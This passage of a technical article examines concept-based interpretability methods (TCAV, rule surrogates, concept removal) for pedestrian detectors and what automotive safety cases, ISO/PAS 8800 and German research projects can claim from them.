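The TCAV score also depends on the layer. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) measured how much it varies in three image classifiers. For the concept "dotted" and the class "zebra" in GoogleNet, the score averaged 0.46 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.22. An analyst could conclude that dots make the network more or less likely to report a zebra, depending on the layer. In one layer, every pattern tested got a high score for "zebra", whether or not zebras have it.

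Their remedy is to merge the vectors from all layers into one. They first compress the vectors to a common length and train a network to align those that belong to the same concept. After merging, they translate the result back into each layer and compute the TCAV score there. For "dotted" in GoogleNet, the standard deviation fell from 0.218 to 0.019.

Some of the improvement in agreement is built in, because the training objective used by He and colleagues includes a direct penalty for differences in the TCAV score between layers. This penalty has three times the weight of the term that keeps the merged vector close to the originals. The scores can also agree across layers and still be wrong.

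The disagreement may also be real. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes concept vectors as inconsistent across layers, meaning that no two vectors from different layers have the same effect when added to the activations. Halfway through its layers, a pedestrian detector might combine legs, arms and heads into general information about people. Changing the leg direction before that point would then affect the score, but changing it later might not. Reporting the results for every layer is therefore more informative than merging them or picking the highest.

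### Rules that imitate the network

A different approach is to describe the network's behaviour with rules that people can read. *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid, 2021) learns such rules from the outputs of probes. The rules form a surrogate, a simple model trained to give the same answers as the network.

They built a dataset of face collages, which they named after Picasso. In half of the pictures, the eyes, nose and mouth are in the right places, and in the other half they are mixed up. They retrained the last layers of three classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50, to tell the two kinds apart. All three were right on more than 99% of 1,998 test pictures. The rest of the method works as follows:

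1. Probes for eyes, mouth and nose mark where each part is in a picture.
2. A program keeps the largest marked area for each part, or the two largest for eyes, and records its centre.
3. It compares the centres and writes down facts such as "the nose is above the mouth" or "the eye is left of the nose".
4. Inductive logic programming, a method that searches for general rules behind a set of facts, finds rules that fit the pictures the network accepted and exclude those it rejected.

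For the last step, Rabold and colleagues used 100 pictures, the 50 for each answer that the network was least certain about. The rule for VGG16 classifies a picture as a face if it contains a nose above a mouth and some third part above the nose. Such a rule can express relations between parts, which a heatmap can't.

The rules gave the same answer as the network on 99.60% of the test pictures for VGG16, 99.05% for AlexNet and 99.75% for ResNeXt. In her dissertation, Schwalbe presents surrogate rules like these as a way for people to inspect an approximation of the network's internal logic.

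The agreement supports only the weaker conclusion that the rules approximate the networks' answers. The networks were right more than 99% of the time, so any rule that describes a correct face will agree with them on about 99% of pictures, however they reach their answers, even if the rule was written by someone who had never seen the networks. The few pictures that a network got wrong are the informative ones, because a rule that captured how the network reaches its answers should make the same mistakes. Rabold and colleagues don't report agreement on these pictures separately.

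VGG16 and ResNeXt also received the same rule, although their architectures are very different. They may work alike, or the rule may describe the task rather than either network. The collages can't show which is true because the parts always occupy the positions of a face's eyes, nose and mouth. A network that checks for a nose in the middle of the picture and a mouth near the bottom would give the same answers as one that checks whether the nose is above the mouth. Moving the whole arrangement to one side would distinguish these two kinds of network.

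Taking the rule's facts from probes doesn't show that the detector uses the body parts either. Probes can show that the network encodes the parts, but the rule could use those facts even if they had no effect on the network's own output, as in the made-up detector. Rabold and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts they chose may not match the features the network relies on.

A surrogate could still help engineers form hypotheses about a pedestrian detector. If the best rule for missed people were "legs visible, head not visible", engineers would know which images to test next.

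### Removing the concept

The most direct test of use is to remove the leg information from the activations and let the rest of the detector run. If $v$ is the leg vector with length 1, the analyst replaces the activations $z$ at each position with

$$z' = z - (v \cdot z)\,v$$

This subtracts the part of $z$ that points along the leg vector and leaves the part at right angles to it unchanged. With $z = (2, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, $v \cdot z$ is 2, so $z' = (0.8, -0.6)$. The leg reading of the new activations is $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$.

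Suppose the score is $2z_1 - z_2$, which has the gradient (2, −1) from the TCAV example. Removing the leg direction lowers the score from 3 to 2.2. This drop of 0.8 is the sensitivity of 0.4 multiplied by the 2 units of "leg" that were present. Removal therefore gives the size of the effect, which a TCAV score leaves out. A real detector's score isn't a simple weighted sum, so the analyst has to measure the drop rather than calculate it. She can also count how many pedestrians the detector misses after the removal.

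The edit in this example also causes a first kind of damage, because it makes the second activation −0.6. Most layers replace negative values with zero, so the later layers have never received such a number. The score might therefore change because the input is strange rather than because the legs are gone. Painted patches cause the same problem in images. A gentler version lowers the leg reading to the average for places without legs. If that average is 1, the new activations are (1.4, 0.2), which are both possible values, and the score falls by only 0.4.

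Removal can also damage other concepts. If $u$ is the arm vector, also with length 1, the arm reading falls by

$$(v \cdot z)(u \cdot v)$$

If the "leg" and "arm" vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, removing 2 units of "leg" also removes 1 unit of "arm". Schwalbe found no negative similarities between body parts, so removing one part is likely to remove some of another. The problem would be much worse if the leg probe mainly responded to people in general. Removing its vector could then make the detector miss nearly everyone, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the detector depends on legs.

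Switching off whole activation maps is cruder still, since one map often responds to several things. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compares this with a narrower method, which sets an activation to zero only when its value falls in the range associated with the concept. If a map had values around 0.3 for wheels and around 0.8 for legs, an analyst could remove the leg values without changing the wheel values.

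By the criterion in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), removing a concept succeeds if the network loses the ability the analyst specified in advance and keeps its others. For example, a captioning network should become bad at describing pictures of dogs when the concept "dog" is removed. It is less obvious what a pedestrian detector should lose when "legs" is removed, because a torso may be enough for a detection. A reasonable prediction is that scores should fall most for people whose legs are visible and whose upper bodies are hidden.

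*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) turns the same idea into a test with numerical limits. The networks have to name patterns that differ in shape, layout and stroke. Removing layout should lower their accuracy at distinguishing layouts to 33%, the rate expected from guessing, while leaving their accuracy on shape and stroke above 75%.

A convincing removal test on a pedestrian detector would need several comparisons:

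- **Random directions, with a change of the same size.** In a layer with 512 maps, a random direction typically accounts for only about 4% of the length of the activations, so simply removing it would do almost nothing. The analyst should instead move the activations along it as far as the leg removal moved them.
- **Directions for other concepts,** such as arms, torsos and pavement. If removing "arm" lowers the score just as much for people whose arms are hidden, the two directions probably share information about people in general.
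- **The direction from the control probe with randomly moved leg masks,** which represents people without representing legs in particular.
- **People whose legs are hidden.** If the average score falls by 0.20 for people with visible legs and by 0.18 for people without, most of the drop is collateral damage. A fall of 0.20 against 0.02 would be good evidence that the detector uses legs.

A small drop needs checking too. The detector may encode legs in more than one direction, so the analyst should train a new leg probe on the edited activations and see whether it still works. Many detectors also send activations from several layers directly to the final stage, so leg information could bypass the edited layer. The detector may also rely on the torso when leg information is missing, so the test should include people with little visible besides their legs. Even a clear drop shows only that the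 detector uses the leg direction. As *Causal Abstraction* points out, such experiments don't show how a network uses a concept, so they wouldn't show whether a missing leg can stop the detector from finding an otherwise visible person.

A limited search found no published experiment that removes a body-part direction from a person detector and measures how its detections change. The gradient test by Mikriukov and colleagues comes closest, but it doesn't remove the direction. Dreyer and colleagues switched off whole activation maps in a detector, but they chose the maps by how much each contributed to a detection, rather than by using a probe for a named body part.

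This experiment wouldn't require retraining the detector, and it would be more informative when combined with the painted-over images. If hiding a woman's legs in the image lowered her score from 0.9 to 0.6, but removing the leg direction left it at 0.9, the detector would seem to use information that the probe doesn't capture, either about her legs or about something else the patch changed. If both interventions lowered the scores of the same people by similar amounts, the analyst would have good reason to think the probe had found the leg information the detector uses.

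## What a safety case can claim from a concept check

A carmaker that ran all of these tests would have probe scores, a list of broken rules and measurements of how detections change after an intervention. Its engineers would still have to explain what the results contribute to the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe.

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, in a format called goal structuring notation. The main claim stands at the top, each claim rests on narrower ones below it, and the evidence is at the bottom. Schwalbe and Schels drew up a template of this kind for neural networks in 2020. The branch that contains the concept check looks like this, slightly shortened:

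- The probability of a systematic fault in the network is low.
  - The network performs safely on a representative test set.
  - The network is robust against small changes to its input.
  - The network uses correct concepts and relations.
    - It uses the essential concepts.
    - It applies sensible reasoning.

A systematic fault is part of the design, so the same conditions trigger it every time, unlike a random fault such as a broken cable. Schwalbe and Schels call a network's internal structure sensible if experts judge it beneficial or necessary for the task. A separate branch of the template covers the faults that remain, which other parts of the system have to prevent, detect or mitigate.

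### Why test results need support

Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues (2020), in *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception*, reached a similar tree by starting from the errors that networks make. They distinguish three kinds:

- **Simple generalization errors.** A detector trained on few rainy images may do badly in rain.
- **Errors of internal logic.** Their invented example is a detector that reports a pedestrian below every traffic light because of a bias in its training data.
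- **Instability.** A change to the image that people can hardly see may alter the output drastically.

The concept check addresses errors of internal logic. The corresponding goal is that the network represents the relevant concepts internally and applies correct logic to them.

Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues justify this goal by pointing out that any tester can try only a limited number of images and has to assume that the detector will behave similarly on similar ones. For example, if it detects a pedestrian, it should still do so after a distant traffic light has changed. But people decide which images count as similar, and the network may respond differently to them.

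A concept check is meant to show that the categories testers use to choose images suit the detector. These are human categories, such as age, weather and how much of the body is visible. A detector needn't recognize people the way humans do, but if it responds to something else entirely, a test set that covers all these categories may still leave large gaps.

### Testing each step of the argument

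The lowest step of the argument is the weakest because Schwalbe and Schels offer concept analysis as evidence that a network "uses essential concepts", but a probe shows only that the network encodes them. They also conclude from earlier studies, which found vectors for many concepts, that a network "naturally internally represents and uses concepts". To test whether the network uses a concept, engineers could add an intervention, or at least a sensitivity test based on the derivative along the concept vector, which Schwalbe and Schels mention as a measure of a concept's influence.

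Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring only that the network represents the relevant concepts. A leg probe that has passed its controls can support that claim for legs. Whether the network uses the leg concept is part of a separate claim, that the network's logic is correct, which needs its own evidence.

They suggest two ways to provide it. Engineers can extract rules from the network and inspect them, but extracted rules may match a network's answers without describing how it reaches them, as with the face collages. Engineers can also write the rules themselves and use a program to prove that the network satisfies them. Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues concede that such proofs mostly require limits on the outputs of individual neurons, which engineers can seldom specify, and that the programs work on only some architectures and are slow on large networks. Even a successful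 proof about "legs" would be about the output of the leg probe, so if the probe responds to trousers, the proven rule would apply to trousers too.

The top step has a different weakness. Its claim is that "the probability of a systematic fault is low", but the template contains no method for deriving a probability from the three claims below it, which provide a miss rate, a size of disturbance that the detector tolerates, and a judgement about concepts. The argument can still be acceptable, since safety arguments may be qualitative, as Schwalbe stresses in her 2023 talk. But readers of a safety case may give a leg score of 0.33 more weight than it deserves because it looks like a measured quantity.

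In the same talk, Schwalbe sets three conditions for any method of producing evidence. The method must be appropriate (in theory, it measures what the argument needs), it must be known to work, and the engineers must have applied it correctly. A leg probe is appropriate for a claim that the detector encodes legs, but not for a claim that it uses them. Engineers can also apply the method badly, as with the digit probe, whose score rose fivefold with better training alone.

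The hardest condition to meet is showing that concept checks work. A good test would be to train several pedestrian detectors on data with a planted shortcut, such as a traffic light above nearly every pedestrian, and several on data without one. Analysts who didn't know which was which would then use concept checks to try to tell them apart. Kim and colleagues did something similar with an image classifier, using captions as the shortcut. If the analysts identified the faulty detectors in 19 of 20 cases, a safety case could cite that figure.

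### Legs encoded, person missed

A detector can encode legs well, use them and still miss people at night. In a made-up detector, one activation $a$ responds to legs. It is 1 in daylight and 0.5 at night, because the contrast is lower. The leg probe computes $\sigma(4a - 1)$ and the detector computes the person score as $\sigma(6a - 4)$. Both outputs have a threshold of 0.5.

By day, the probe outputs 0.95 and the person score is 0.88, so both are right. At night, the probe outputs 0.73 and still finds the leg, but the person score falls to 0.27 and the detector misses the person. An intervention wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the score really does depend on $a$. It would confirm that the detector uses legs, which is true. (The rule monitor would catch this particular miss.)

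Feifel scattered black and white pixels over a street image, and a modern detector no longer found the pedestrian directly in front of the car, even though a human could still plainly see the person's body. He adds that twilight and motion blur can also change an image's pixels considerably.

Conversely, a detector can rely partly on context and still be reliable. Another made-up detector computes the person score as $\sigma(5b + 2c - 3)$, where $b$ is the visible share of a person's body and $c$ is 1 if there is pavement and 0 otherwise.

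| Situation | $b$ | $c$ | Person score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole person on pavement | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Whole person on grass | 1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Half-hidden person on pavement | 0.5 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Half-hidden person on grass | 0.5 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Empty pavement | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |

With a threshold of 0.5, this detector finds everyone in full view, wherever they are, and doesn't report people on empty pavements. The pavement helps it find half-hidden people. If engineers removed the pavement term to stop the detector relying on the background, and changed nothing else, it would miss the half-hidden person on the pavement as well.

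Whether this use of context is acceptable depends on where the vehicle drives. On city streets it probably prevents accidents. On a motorway, the detector would miss somebody crouching behind a broken-down car on a grass verge. A safety case therefore has to specify which people the detector would miss when the context is absent, and how often the vehicle will meet them, rather than treat every sign of context use as a defect.

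### One strand of evidence among several

Defenders of concept checks can accept all of this, because they never proposed approving a car on the basis of its leg score. Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues argue that a safety case should draw on every type of evidence. In their view, testing and verification alone can't provide enough confidence, and good development practice can't make up the difference because there is too little experience with networks on the road. The concept check is meant to find faults that a test set may not reveal.

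Such faults may barely change the overall miss rate. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, 20 of them in unusual places, and the detector misses all 20 because of the setting. This adds only 0.2 percentage points to the miss rate, and a rise from 2.0% to 2.2%, for example, is easy to overlook. Swapping the backgrounds of a few hundred ordinary images could expose the problem.

How much a strand of evidence is worth depends on how differently it turns out for good and bad detectors. Suppose an engineer thinks that there is a 20% chance that her detector relies on a dangerous scene shortcut. She expects 95% of sound detectors to get a good leg score, but also 85% of detectors with the shortcut, because even classifiers that weren't trained to find people encode legs. If her detector gets a good score, the probability of a shortcut becomes

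$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.85}{0.2 \times 0.85 + 0.8 \times 0.95} \approx 0.18$$

The good score has hardly changed the probability that the detector uses the shortcut. A poor score would have raised it to 43%. Suppose she instead tests the detector by swapping backgrounds, and expects 90% of sound detectors but only 20% of those with the shortcut to pass. A pass would lower the probability of the shortcut from 20% to about 5%.

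These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for pedestrian detectors, but any similar numbers lead to the same conclusion. The defenders' reply works well for interventions and poor probe scores, but not for good probe scores, which are the results a carmaker would most like to present. Adding more strands of evidence helps only if they can fail separately. A good leg score and a low number of rule breaches may both come from the same misaligned probe, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than either alone.

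### What each result permits

The table assumes that the probe has passed the controls for alignment and that the analyst has compared each intervention with a suitable control.

| Result | The safety case may claim | It may not claim |
|---|---|---|
| Good leg-probe score | The tested layer encodes visible legs in images like those tested. | The detector uses legs, or finds people reliably. |
| Poor leg-probe score | This probe could not read legs well from this layer, so engineers need to investigate. | The detector has no information about legs. |
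| Rule breach: a limb but no person box | The probe and the detector disagree about this image, and one of them is probably wrong. | The detector has missed a person. |
| No rule breach | The probe and the detector agree about this image. | Nobody is missing from the detector's output. |
| Person score falls after removal of leg information | The detector uses this information, with an effect of the measured size in the tested images. | It uses legs sensibly, or copes when they are hidden. |
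| Detections survive a change of background | These people do not need their original background to be detected. | The detector relies on no other context. |

Most of the results are more useful for finding a defect than for showing that there is none. If removing the traffic light from a single street image makes the detector miss a pedestrian, that establishes a problem. But even many changes that don't affect detection can't rule out every shortcut, because the analyst tests only the shortcuts she has thought of. For example, she may test pavements, crossings and traffic lights while the detector relies on pushchairs.

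A safety case can still make a limited claim from a search that found nothing. If $n$ independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For example, if 300 pedestrians are still detected after their backgrounds are changed, the rate of lost detections is probably below 1% for people and backgrounds sampled the same way. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the analyst would need about 30,000 pedestrians with no losses. The claim also covers only the tested network. Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues point out that engineers often compress a trained network before installing it, and then have to show that the earlier safety arguments still hold. The analyst would therefore need to repeat the concept check on the compressed network.

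### Who sets the pass mark?

A requirement such as "the detector shall represent legs" can't be checked until somebody decides what score is good enough. Schwalbe and Schels let experts decide which concepts are sensible, but give no minimum score for a concept.

Any pass mark for a concept check would be hard to justify at present. If the pass mark for legs were 0.25, Mask R-CNN would pass at 0.264 and EfficientDet D1 would fail at 0.246. Tuning the probes' thresholds would raise the scores to 0.326 and 0.310, and both would pass although neither detector had changed. Better leg outlines could move the scores further. A pass mark therefore needs a fixed procedure that specifies the labels, images, layer, loss and threshold.

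A pass mark for a concept score also needs a justification. Engineers can relate a miss rate to harm by estimating how often the car will meet pedestrians and what happens if it misses one. Nobody knows how many more pedestrians a detector misses when its leg score falls from 0.33 to 0.25. Measuring both across many detectors trained on the same images would show whether they are related and so whether there is any basis for a pass mark.

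Until then, two kinds of criterion seem easier to defend. The first requires the leg probe to clearly outperform both the probe with misplaced leg masks and the same probe on an untrained copy of the detector. This is a minimum for claiming that training produced a representation of legs, but it does not measure safety. The second tests the detector's output directly. For example, changing the background must not make the detector lose more than 1% of clearly visible pedestrians within stopping distance. The 1% still needs a justification, which comes from the same risk calculation as the permitted miss rate.

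The manufacturer will usually propose these criteria because it knows the detector and the vehicle best. But it also wants to sell the car, so it should set the criteria before seeing the results, and an independent assessor should be able to reject them. Otherwise engineers could try several layers, losses and thresholds and report whichever combination passed.

### ISO/PAS 8800

The newest international guidance, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), leaves the decision largely to each project. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI systems in vehicles. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a type of document it can publish more quickly than a full standard.

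ISO states in the introduction that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk are not possible, because AI applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast. The document instead sets out principles for an assurance argument that each project must build itself. Its scope statement says that it concentrates on machine learning in general, not on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. A carmaker therefore can't point to an official minimum score for a leg probe.

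ISO's draft of August 2024 includes explainability in an annex on architectural and development measures, under the headings "Verifying feature selection", "Attention or saliency maps" and "Interpretable latent features". The last heading fits concept vectors well, because latent features are the activations inside a network. But the annex is informative, so it offers guidance without imposing requirements. The draft also groups all three with measures for training a network, such as data augmentation, which is closer to Feifel's approach of building body parts into the detector than to probing a finished one.

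Another annex in the draft contains an example argument for machine learning with "assurance claim points", which mark places where the argument needs extra justification. ISO gives separate examples for an assumption, an inference and a piece of evidence. A concept check needs all three. The assumption is that heads and legs are the right concepts, the inference is that a detector that encodes these concepts also uses them, and the evidence is the probe score. An engineer who had to justify each of these separately could hardly overlook the gap between encoding a concept and using it.

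### From KI Absicherung to Safe AI Engineering

According to Valeo's final report on its part of KI Absicherung (2022), the project's partners wanted methods that look inside a network to turn a black box into an ever lighter "grey box", whose behaviour engineers can observe, assess and influence. Valeo compares this with medicine, where doctors may watch a patient from outside, take measurements directly or intervene in the body. The project accordingly divided its methods into external ones, introspective ones, which include probes, and ones that change the network. The partners hoped only to make the remaining risk easier to estimate, and accepted that they could not exclude it. The safety arguments that Valeo's report sets out as diagrams include robustness against disturbances and the representativeness of a dataset.

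In the thesis he defended in December 2025, Feifel writes that automated driving has no conclusive and widely accepted safety argument, and that how to apply ISO 21448 to perception remains an open question. He may have written this before the KI Absicherung project ended in June 2022, however, because his introduction still describes the project as ongoing.

The successor project runs from March 2025 to February 2028. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering*, it has 24 partners and a budget of 34.5 million euros, and builds on KI Absicherung's results. The partners include Mercedes-Benz, Porsche, Opel, Bosch, Continental, the testing company TÜV AI.Lab and Germany's federal highway research institute.

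They are again working with a pedestrian detector, in three use cases of increasing complexity. They plan to use real and synthetic images, assess quality metrics against the relevant safety standards, including ISO/PAS 8800, and apply new methods for monitoring and explaining the detector. The safety argument is supposed to cover the system's whole life, from planning to monitoring on the road.

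Fraunhofer IKS shares responsibility for the formal side of that argument. Its researchers derive safety requirements and acceptance criteria from the standards and write them as "design contracts", which state what each component must guarantee. They also want to measure how far a component fulfils its contract and how much confidence the argument deserves. This could give pass marks a firmer basis. For example, a contract might require a detector to keep at least 99% of its detections when the background changes. A useful contract about a leg score would be much harder to write, because no other component of the car depends on that score.

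The project's stated aim is to contribute to official approval. The two 2020 templates and Fraunhofer IKS's description of the new project cite no safety case or vehicle approval that relied on a concept check. Schwalbe and Schels left completing the argument tree to later work. A manufacturer may have used such a check internally, since manufacturers don't have to publish their safety cases.
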